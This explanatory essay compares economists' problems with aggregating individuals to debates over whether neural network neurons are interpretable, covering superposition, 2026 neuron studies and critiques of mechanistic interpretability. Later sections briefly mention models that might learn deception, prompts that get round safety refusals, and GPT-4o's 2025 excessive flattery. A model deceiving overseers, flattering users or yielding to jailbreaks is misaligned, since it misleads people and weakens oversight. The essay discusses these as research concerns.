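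### Several equilibria, and unstable ones

Economists usually predict a policy's effect by comparing the equilibria before and after it. This works best if there is only one equilibrium in each case and the economy tends to return to it, but rational choice doesn't guarantee either condition. If the baker and the farmer were slightly willing to switch to whichever food became very cheap, their economy would have at least three equilibria: the unstable one at £1, one with much cheaper bread and one with much more expensive bread. Nobody could predict which to expect from knowing only that both people are rational.

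According to Debreu's lecture, if demand is smooth enough, then apart from a negligible set of exceptions an economy has a finite number of separate equilibria, and a small change in the economy moves each of them only slightly. Debreu thought this essential, because otherwise the slightest error in the data could lead to entirely different predictions. An economist who knew which equilibrium the economy was in, and that it was stable, could therefore predict the effect of a small change. Kirman considers this argument "full of pitfalls" and observes that macroeconomists don't generally rely on it. It doesn't cover large changes or establish that the equilibrium is stable. According to *Still Dead After All These Years* (1999), a working paper on why general equilibrium theory failed here, analysts blame both the difficulty of aggregation and the unpredictability of individual preferences.

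### Kirman's case against the representative agent

Kirman thinks this explains why the representative agent became popular. Macroeconomists wanted models that were rigorously based on individual choice and had a unique and stable equilibrium. A crowd of rational consumers does not guarantee such an equilibrium, so they assumed a single textbook consumer, which does. On his account, the equilibrium is unique and stable because the model assumes one consumer, not because of anything economists know about people.

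Kirman adds that a representative who fits the data before a policy change may not fit afterwards. This is a problem because economists adopted the method to predict the effects of policy. A household that spends 60p of each extra pound would represent the tenant and the landlord well as long as they shared extra income equally. But using that household to predict the effect of a £100 transfer between them would give zero, which is £60 out. His own example is a study by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of limits on borrowing to buy shares. The limits affect only some investors, so a change in the limits also changes the representative investor.

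Even a representative consumer whose choices always match the group's combined choices can be a bad guide to the welfare of anyone in the group. Michael Jerison constructed a case in which the representative prefers one of two situations and both of the people represented prefer the other. Gorman, as quoted by Cherchye and colleagues, had called the representative an "odd chap" who might be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable".

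It is also unclear what economists learn when a model that treats the whole population as one consumer fails a test. In the United States, total consumption is smoother than a standard theory of saving would predict for one far-sighted consumer, and many economists took this as evidence against the theory. Richard Clarida then built a model of people who differ only in age and who all follow the theory and save for retirement. Their total consumption is about as smooth as the real figures. The theory of individual behaviour may have been right, and the mistake may have been to test it as if the whole population were one consumer.

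I find the policy objection the most damaging of these because it requires only that people respond differently and that a policy treat them differently, both of which are common. It does not depend on unusual preferences or multiple equilibria.

### Order that comes from differences

Certain differences between people can make total demand follow a regular pattern, though making people more alike does not. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income group contains fewer people than the one below it, total demand for each good falls when its price rises, even if not every individual's demand does.

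The reasoning is short. When the price of a good rises by a penny, a household that buys x units of it becomes x pence poorer. It also switches to other goods, which can only reduce its demand. The one thing that could raise demand is a household buying more of the good because it is poorer. The effect of being poorer is

−x · (dx/dy)

where y is income, so the danger is that x·(dx/dy) is negative on average. But x·(dx/dy) is half the slope of x². A household with no income buys nothing, so x² starts at zero, and it can never go below zero. As income increases, x² therefore cannot fall until it has risen by at least as much. If there are more households at lower incomes, the rises count for more than the falls, and the average cannot be negative. (This assumes that incomes do not depend on prices and that tastes are similarly mixed at every income.)

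Real incomes do not have this shape, since few people are at the very bottom and many are in the middle. Kirman accepts this objection but reports that Hildenbrand later found an argument that avoids it. Jean-Michel Grandmont obtained a similar result using preferences instead of incomes. In his example, there is a single stable equilibrium if tastes are spread widely enough, and people need not be rational as long as they stay within their budgets. Kirman calls this "highly destructive" for economists who think orderly markets must come from individuals making the best possible choices.

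Hildenbrand concluded that economists should stop trying to derive market behaviour from optimising individuals and instead study how behaviour is distributed across a population. Few colleagues followed him. Kirman wanted a larger, different change, to models in which people respond to prices but also deal directly with one another, imitate each other and build reputations.

### Hoover's comparison with a gas

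Hoover (2001), in *Does Macroeconomics Need Microfoundations?*, compares the problem with the physics of gases. Physicists can derive the law that links a gas's pressure, volume and temperature from the mechanics of its molecules if they also assume that, across the whole collection, molecules are equally likely to move in every direction. They also have to connect the two levels, for example by matching temperature to the molecules' average energy, because a single molecule has no temperature. In this comparison, a modeller who uses a representative agent treats the gas "as if it were one big molecule". Hoover expects that any genuine microfoundations for macroeconomics will need similar assumptions about how people's characteristics are distributed, as Hildenbrand's did.

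Hoover accepts that the economy depends on the individuals in it, so an exact copy of all of them and their circumstances would have the same output and inflation. But he denies that economists can reduce the economy to individuals, because individuals think about the economy as a whole. A parent saving for a child's education has to guess future inflation and interest rates. The parent cannot model every other household, so they use a crude rule, such as expecting future rates to equal the average of past ones. A description of the parent's reasoning therefore refers to economy-wide quantities.

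This argument seems stronger for explanation than for prediction. The parent's guess about inflation is still a fact about one person, and a modeller who knew everyone's guesses and rules could add up the results. Poledna and colleagues simulated Austrians who form expectations about growth and inflation in this way, and the simulation runs without difficulty.

Some economists defend one-agent models as a step towards models that represent every individual. Hoover (2006), in *Microfoundations and the Ontology of Macroeconomics*, calls this an "eschatological justification" because it excuses the faults of present models by promising perfect ones later. *Reductionism in Economics* (2022) rejects it at greater length. Hoover allows that a representative agent may be a useful idealisation, but then it has to be justified by its results, like the older Keynesian models, and its users cannot claim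 to be more rigorous than anyone else.

### What full knowledge of the individuals would give

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that, for every permitted pattern of total demand, some group of rational people would produce it. But a particular group produces only one pattern, so an economist who knows every person's preferences and endowment can still use Debreu's formula to find total excess demand at any prices by addition, as in the table for the baker and the farmer.

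Finding the equilibrium takes more work but is often practical. Debreu describes an algorithm that searches for prices at which excess demand is close to zero. With ten goods and each edge of the price space divided into 100 steps, it rarely needed more than 2,000 iterations, and a 1970s mainframe usually finished in under 15 seconds. To predict which of several equilibria the economy will reach, the economist would also need to know how prices adjust.

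The theorem therefore limits what can be inferred from knowing only what kind of parts make up an economy, not what can be inferred from knowing the parts themselves. Hildenbrand's result shows that partial knowledge can also help. Later economists proved that, under suitable conditions, individual preferences can be worked out from total demand if one can observe how it changes with both prices and the distribution of income.

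### Neurons can add up to almost any function

Kirman and Hoover compare economies with physical and biological systems, and Hoover also discusses minds and brains, but neither writes about artificial neural networks. However, a theorem about networks plays a similar role.

Many networks use ReLU neurons, whose nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one large enough layer of these neurons can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Mathematicians proved the first versions around 1989 for other types of neuron and later extended them to nearly every nonlinear type.

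With one input, it is easy to see why. Three ReLU neurons can make a tent:

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

This tent-shaped function is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, falls back to zero at x = 3 and stays there. You can copy a curve by centring overlapping tents at evenly spaced points, each as tall as the curve is at that point. Their sum connects the curve's values at those points with straight lines, and narrower tents give a closer match.

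If we know only that a network consists of ReLU neurons, we know almost nothing about what it does. Its output will be continuous and made of flat pieces, much as total excess demand will be continuous and obey Walras's law. As in economics, the theorem limits what we can infer from the kind of part alone. But anyone who has the network's weights can calculate its output exactly.

The two theorems differ in where the complexity lies. An economy needs only as many people as goods, but their preferences can be as complicated as the function requires. A ReLU neuron always has just one weight per input and a constant, and a network handles a more complicated function by having more neurons and different weights. A neuron is therefore quick to describe in full, but a person's preferences might not be.

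Gorman's problem also has a counterpart in neural networks. Suppose one neuron adds 0.9 to a token's score for each unit of its output and another adds 0.3. Moving one unit of activity from one to the other changes the score by 0.6 but leaves the layer's total activity the same. Economies and transformers are also alike in that their parts influence one another through a shared medium. People in Debreu's economy respond only to prices, and a transformer's components respond to the residual stream, though the stream carries far more numbers than a short list of prices.

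### Where networks differ from economies

Economists have to infer people's preferences from what they buy, and nobody could trace the decisions of a whole population. Hoover calls this the Cournot problem, after the economist who described it in 1838. Researchers can read all of a neural network's weights, so it is much easier to go from knowing what kind of parts a network has to knowing the individual parts, even if the full list is too long for a person to understand.

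Researchers can also repeat an experiment exactly, or with a single component changed. Economists could not rerun the 1970s without the rise in oil prices to see how much it had contributed to inflation.

The Lucas critique does not apply literally to neural networks, because a single neuron does not form expectations as Hoover's parent does when worrying about inflation. A neuron applies the same formula to its inputs, whatever anyone announces, until someone changes its weights. The critique's concern about changed conditions still applies.

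Finally, people in the economists' models arrive at the market with their own tastes and possessions, whereas training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce a single measure of error. A neuron's weights may therefore make sense only alongside those of other neurons, for instance if one neuron partly cancels another. This makes it riskier to study a neuron in isolation than to study a household. But training also selects a small and unusual subset of the networks that the universal approximation theorem covers. Trained networks may share regularities that nobody could deduce from the properties of a ReLU neuron, just as Hildenbrand found order in the distribution of incomes that he could not have found in any one consumer.

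## The view that neurons and circuits are readable and will add up

The most optimistic interpretability researchers think training does leave networks with a regularity of this kind. They think a trained neuron usually does one thing that a person can describe in a sentence, and that neurons combine into circuits a person can follow. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add to the residual stream, so understanding every neuron would explain the whole layer. Much of the field gave up on this idea in the early 2020s, but it came back in October 2026.

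### A car hidden among dogs

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues made the original case in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They argued that networks contain meaningful features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that people can understand both. In one circuit, a car-detecting neuron gets positive input from window detectors in the upper part of the image and wheel detectors in the lower part. Someone who has read those weights can predict that a picture with the wheels above the windows will excite the neuron less.

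*Zoom In* also contained two examples that undermined this optimism. In one, a neuron labelled 4e:55 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the other, a car feature seemed to spread in the next layer across neurons that responded to dogs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to apparently unrelated things, and superposition became their main explanation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks with more features to store than neurons, and found that the networks packed the extra features into shared directions if the features seldom occurred together.

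*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

Under superposition, a network represents features in the same neuron only because they don't interfere with each other, so knowing some of the features a neuron responds to barely helps predict the others. This is why many researchers stopped interpreting individual neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders.

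### Rereading the cat and car neuron

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread both examples.

The new reading depends on looking at both ends of a neuron's range, which Cammarata calls its poles. In an image model, the positive pole is whatever excites the neuron most and the negative pole whatever suppresses it most. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, reports that his team found the positive pole of 4e:55 to be V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, the tapering front of a car, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat. The negative pole was round things, such as balls and wheels.

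The earlier researchers had relied on an algorithm that draws the image a neuron responds to most strongly. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so the drawings included whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. The flames and the fireboat are good evidence for the new interpretation, because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars".

The supposed dog neurons turned out to respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, such as a car seen head-on. If the network had stored the car feature across these neurons, some later neuron should combine their outputs to recover it. Cammarata says that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit that spreads a feature across neurons and later recovers it.

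### Neurons that branch

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. In this account, a neuron starts with one narrow function during training and then develops related ones from it. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

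If Cammarata is right, a neuron's main job should give some idea of its other jobs. But the idea may be better at explaining those jobs in hindsight than at predicting them. Leiphone illustrates it with a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, but few people would have guessed broccoli from the flowers, and almost any two things could probably be linked in five steps. Cammarata's stronger evidence is that he has watched neurons grow this way during training.

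He also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. Leiphone reports that his team cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable but covered more, with one combining ten detectors for curves at different angles. Superposition would suggest instead that unrelated features end up sharing neurons. The test is weaker than it sounds, though, because superposition works only when features seldom coincide. Almost every photograph contains many curves, so the theory gives little reason to expect superposition in that layer.

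In another experiment, Cammarata changed InceptionV1's architecture but kept its size and training data. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. In the new version, he counts 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. The smaller ones made coarser distinctions, with one neuron for cars in general, say, instead of several for different kinds.

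Evidence against neuron-based explanations may therefore not carry over from older networks to newer ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations, and user-study participants found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet predates the architectural improvements he credits.

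### Nine poles in ten

In most recent language models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here h is the stream, and g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign of the activation. If g·h is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u·h is 2 and about −5.7 when u·h is −2. If g·h is −3, the activation is close to zero for both values of u·h.

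A negative activation adds the opposite of the neuron's usual pattern to the stream. Positive and negative activations can have quite different meanings, so a neuron with one clear job for each has two jobs. Cammarata counts them separately.

From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. In another study that year, human raters gave the median neuron in a one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14.

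Cammarata explains that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool also assigned it some unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool did not detect because it processed only the preceding text. Cammarata wants readers to treat the percentage as a rough indication.

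It also helps to look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one function.

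### Testing neurons one at a time

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay. Cammarata is also a co-author of the paper, which studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each MLP layer in an MoE model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token.

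They first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss was 2.0 before, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058, so the probability of the right token typically falls by about 6%.

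This shows that the weak activations contribute little to average performance, which gives some support to Cammarata's habit of concentrating on strong ones. But the weak activations could still matter a great deal in rare cases, because the same rise would result if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the other became about 330 times less likely. The test also cannot be used to predict which neurons will matter, because the researchers have to run the model to find out which activations are strongest.

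Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, one neuron is mainly about Colorado, with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways.

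In a detection test, a second model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a real forecast, since the judge works from the words alone. But random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on Colorado, the judge mostly needs to notice Colorado, and telling those passages from ones about Utah would be harder. Even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages the judge flags can be wrong if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

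**Simulation.** Here the judge had to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model worse, and then put the estimates in place of the real values:

recovery = (loss when off − loss with estimates) ÷ (loss when off − lowest loss achievable in the test)

The result was 73%. If switching off a neuron did 100 units of damage and the test allowed at most 90 to be restored, the estimates would restore about 66. So a description of a sentence or two captures most of what a neuron does for the model when it fires strongly, but misses about a quarter of the restorable effect.

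In the synthesis test, the agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens did. This may be the most impressive of the three results. But it tests only whether a description identifies something that excites the neuron, and a description could pass while missing half of the neuron's other functions.

### From one neuron to the model

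Predicting what one neuron will do is not enough to predict what the model will do. Someone who knows that the Colorado neuron will fire on a question about Denver can expect it to push the model toward Colorado-related words. But whether the model answers correctly, refuses or makes something up depends on everything else that writes to the residual stream.

The 73% is also a score for one neuron at a time, with the rest of the model running normally. Suppose someone replaced all 320 strong neurons in a layer with estimates, and each mistake shifted a token's score by one unit. The total error would be about 18 units if the mistakes were independent and 320 if they all pointed the same way. The next layer would then receive the wrong inputs. Economists know a similar difficulty, though none of these researchers mentions it. Debreu's formula gives a population's total demand correctly if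 the economist knows each person's demand exactly. With only a short description of each person, the economist would make errors and have to check whether they cancel.

A different objection concerns the texts used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a theory proves its worth by predicting what happens in new situations. It suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps you predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would. The Colorado neuron would often fail to meet this standard, because a reader can see that a prompt is about Colorado. A neuron that revealed something absent from the prompt,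 such as a plan to refuse, would be more useful.

### Is there superposition in the neurons at all?

Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for the early examples of tangled neurons. Linsefors (2026) makes a more limited claim in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. In transformers that are using their full capacity, Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

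One reason is noise. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so reading one feature while k others are active gives an error of about √(k/d). With 40 active features in a stream of 4,000 dimensions, the error is 0.1, which is tolerable for a feature of strength 1. A neuron that represents a single feature can also filter out this noise by giving almost no output unless its input is well above 0.1. If each neuron represented several features, the neurons would add more interference, and later layers would have to compute with it. Linsefors thinks superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

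The stream also needs compression more than the neurons do, because every layer writes to the same few thousand numbers, while each layer has its own neurons, and a large model has over a million in total. Linsefors's remaining evidence comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's MLPs into subcomponents. VPD finds fewer active subcomponents than there are neurons, which would be surprising if the neurons were storing extra features.

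Other researchers still assume the opposite. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, treats neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each activation contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. The paper describes this as one of the main obstacles to reading a network's weights the way one reads a program.

Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, which is an obvious difficulty for Linsefors, but a fact doesn't need a neuron to itself. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments showing that language models store F facts in roughly F log F parameters, close to the theoretical minimum. It also gives a formula for building an MLP that does this without training. For a million facts, log F is about 20 (in base 2), so ignoring constant factors, each fact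 takes about 20 weights. If each neuron has 8,000 weights, that works out to about 400 facts per neuron.

Such a neuron can still be readable if it stands for a concept that many facts share, like the neuron for "John". Shone and Dunlap found something close to this. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This supports the view that neurons are readable, but it also means that nobody can tell from one neuron whether a model knows a fact, because that depends on how a whole group of neurons combines.

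### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study by a group that posts on LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group let loss rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons they had to keep per token in each model.

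In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
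| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share suggests that larger models use their neurons more selectively, but the number of neurons used matters more for anyone trying to follow a computation. A person who read one neuron description every ten seconds, without a break, would need 33 days to get through the 286,000 neurons behind a single token of the largest Gemma model.

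Supporters of the bottom-up view have two reasonable answers. First, AI agents already write the descriptions, so they can read them too. Second, explaining one behaviour takes far fewer neurons than keeping every aspect of a prediction intact. As inneratom-ai acknowledge, the research lab Transluce had already found small, faithful circuits of neurons for individual behaviours.

The study also qualifies Goodfire's 7.8% figure, which leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This expert runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, they kept about 18% of the active ones. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss limit, which is still sparse but less so than 7.8%.

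The router may also be part of the reason neurons look selective. If it sent an expert mostly punctuation, a neuron in that expert could look like a clean comma detector because it seldom received anything else. In two MoE models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet checked Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. They plan to test the 90% estimate in their next study.

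### 90% of neurons and 0.01% of the workings

Cammarata's essay drew a strong public reaction, according to the news site Newsroom America (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

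Potts's complaint was reasonable in October, when the main figures for language models came from preliminary audits. The companion paper has since added proper measurements of individual neurons, but it does less to address the second half of the complaint, which is about the underlying problems.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they do not conflict. Cammarata counts the neuron poles for which someone can name a main job, while Hilton is describing how much of the model's workings people understand. A name covers little of those workings. "Responds to the *Titanic*" is a few words, but the neuron has thousands of weights that determine exactly when it fires and what happens next. A list of separate descriptions also leaves out the interactions between neurons. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs,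 and the list would be incomplete even if only a tiny fraction of those pairs mattered. Someone could therefore label nearly every neuron and still understand very little of the whole network.

Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

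## The view that behaviour is emergent and must be studied from above

Researchers who see neural networks as complex systems think that the main question is how neurons combine, and that labelling neurons one at a time will not answer it. They expect a large model's important behaviours to come from huge numbers of interacting parts, and they recommend studying those behaviours at the scale where they appear.

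### Anderson and the sugar molecule

The physicist Philip Anderson gave this position its slogan in the title of his paper *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can start from them and "reconstruct the universe".

His main example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out, so over time the molecule is as symmetrical as the laws of physics require. A similar molecule twice as heavy flips at a tenth of the rate, and sugar, with about 40 atoms, never flips. Sugar obeys the same laws as ammonia, but a chemist has to treat each molecule as permanently left- or right-handed, which would be very hard to work out from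 the laws alone. Physicists also knew every law needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

Knowing the formula for a neuron is like knowing the laws of physics in Anderson's argument. But interpretability researchers also have the weights, and they mostly start with a behaviour, such as closing a string, and look for the parts responsible. Anderson praised explanations that go down a level in this way, such as the biochemistry of genes, though he expected building up from the parts to be all but impossible. His essay is therefore a better argument against forecasting new behaviours from components than against looking for circuits.

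Anderson closed with what he called two examples from economics. In one, Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us, and Hemingway replies that they have more money. Anderson doesn't elaborate, but Gorman's condition for adding up households is that the rich spend an extra pound the same way as everyone else, as Hemingway's reply suggests they do.

### Weather without molecules

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources because AI models are complex systems. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.) They were answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had written a month earlier that deception could emerge during training and that catching it would require seeing inside models. Both sides agree that behaviour emerges,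 but they disagree about whether this is a reason to study models' internals.

The first argument for this view is that a model consists of a huge number of components with weak, nonlinear connections, so studying a single component reveals little. Scientists who study such systems look for large-scale patterns instead. Meteorologists, for instance, study the weather without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere.

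However, meteorologists do not work purely from the top down either. A standard forecasting model divides the atmosphere into cells, typically several kilometres across, and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It then uses known physics to calculate how the cells affect one another over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. Storms come out of the calculation. An interpretability researcher could reply that features and circuits are the cells. (Neural networks trained on past weather now rival these models, but they learn from records that physics-based models helped to produce.)

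Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules partly because nitrogen molecules are interchangeable, and partly because the mass, momentum and energy of a volume of air are sums over its molecules, and these totals follow laws that don't refer to individual molecules. Neither condition clearly holds in a trained network. Replacing the Colorado neuron with a copy of the "John" neuron would change what the model can do, and nobody has found a quantity comparable to energy. The analogy with weather is a good reason to look for units larger than a neuron, but it doesn't identify those units.

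Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models largely keep their behaviour after losing entire layers. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, concludes from similar evidence that circuits probably cannot explain networks fully "even in principle". This seems too strong. Each layer adds two terms to a running total, so removing one layer from an 80-layer model takes away 2 of 161 terms, although it also changes the inputs to later layers. Other components may also compensate for the missing layer. A circuit-based account could include these backups, but it would be longer, and researchers who ablate one component at a time will tend to miss them.

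### A terabyte in a paragraph

The second argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind probably can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers want an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If so short a text captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller in the first place. Shortening an explanation also removes unusual cases, where the risks often arise.

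This is a convincing argument against explanations that are both short and complete, but not against long explanations that machines could read. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda mentions the possibility of AI systems working as researchers and inspecting every feature of a sparse autoencoder. Software engineers already work on programs with millions of lines by looking up the part they need, though nobody remembers the whole program.

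It also leaves room for short explanations of single behaviours, like the 12-node string-closing circuit. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a forum post, accepts that fully understanding a model, down to the neuron, is neither likely nor desirable. But it argues that an engineer can check a bridge without studying the crystals in the steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. If networks separate into scales in the same way, perhaps only a handful of high-level behaviours are active at each token, and checking them all for deception could take little effort. The post presents this as plausible but gives it no more than even odds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture, which they call the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism".

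The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a short account of how a model usually refuses dangerous requests may be accurate and still omit the one prompt in a million that gets round the refusal. Nanda accepts much of this. He doubts that any method can give high confidence about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations, and he defends interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

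### The field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott's third argument is that more than a decade of work has produced almost nothing of lasting use. They give five examples, some more damaging than others.

One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. Researchers found in 2020 that some of these maps barely changed when they set layers of the network to random values. This is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence against explanations based on neurons or circuits, because saliency maps do not describe either. Another example is the drawings of what excites a neuron in an image model. Cammarata agrees that these misled people, but he attributes the problem to the drawings rather than the neurons.

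Two examples from language models are more troubling. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but it vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. Those components explained less when the team slightly changed the task's format.

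In March 2025, DeepMind researchers made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe is a simple baseline that fits a single direction to labelled examples.

The list predates the neuron studies of 2026 and the circuits that Gao and colleagues used to predict errors in small models, so "roughly nonexistent" no longer fairly describes the scientific returns. It is closer to the truth about safety. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but concedes this point. He credits interpretability with improving the design of models. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025,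 people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit at any stage. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now, while investing in interpretability for the long term.

Potts also replies to the argument from complexity. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding life. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it does not show that knowing a network's parts will make its behaviour easy to predict. The Game of Life is also closed and deterministic, but people still had to run the R pentomino to see how it would settle.

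### Reading truthfulness from a whole layer

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons at once. Zou and colleagues, who named it, cite Anderson and borrow a distinction from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the connections between individual neurons and another by the activity of whole populations.

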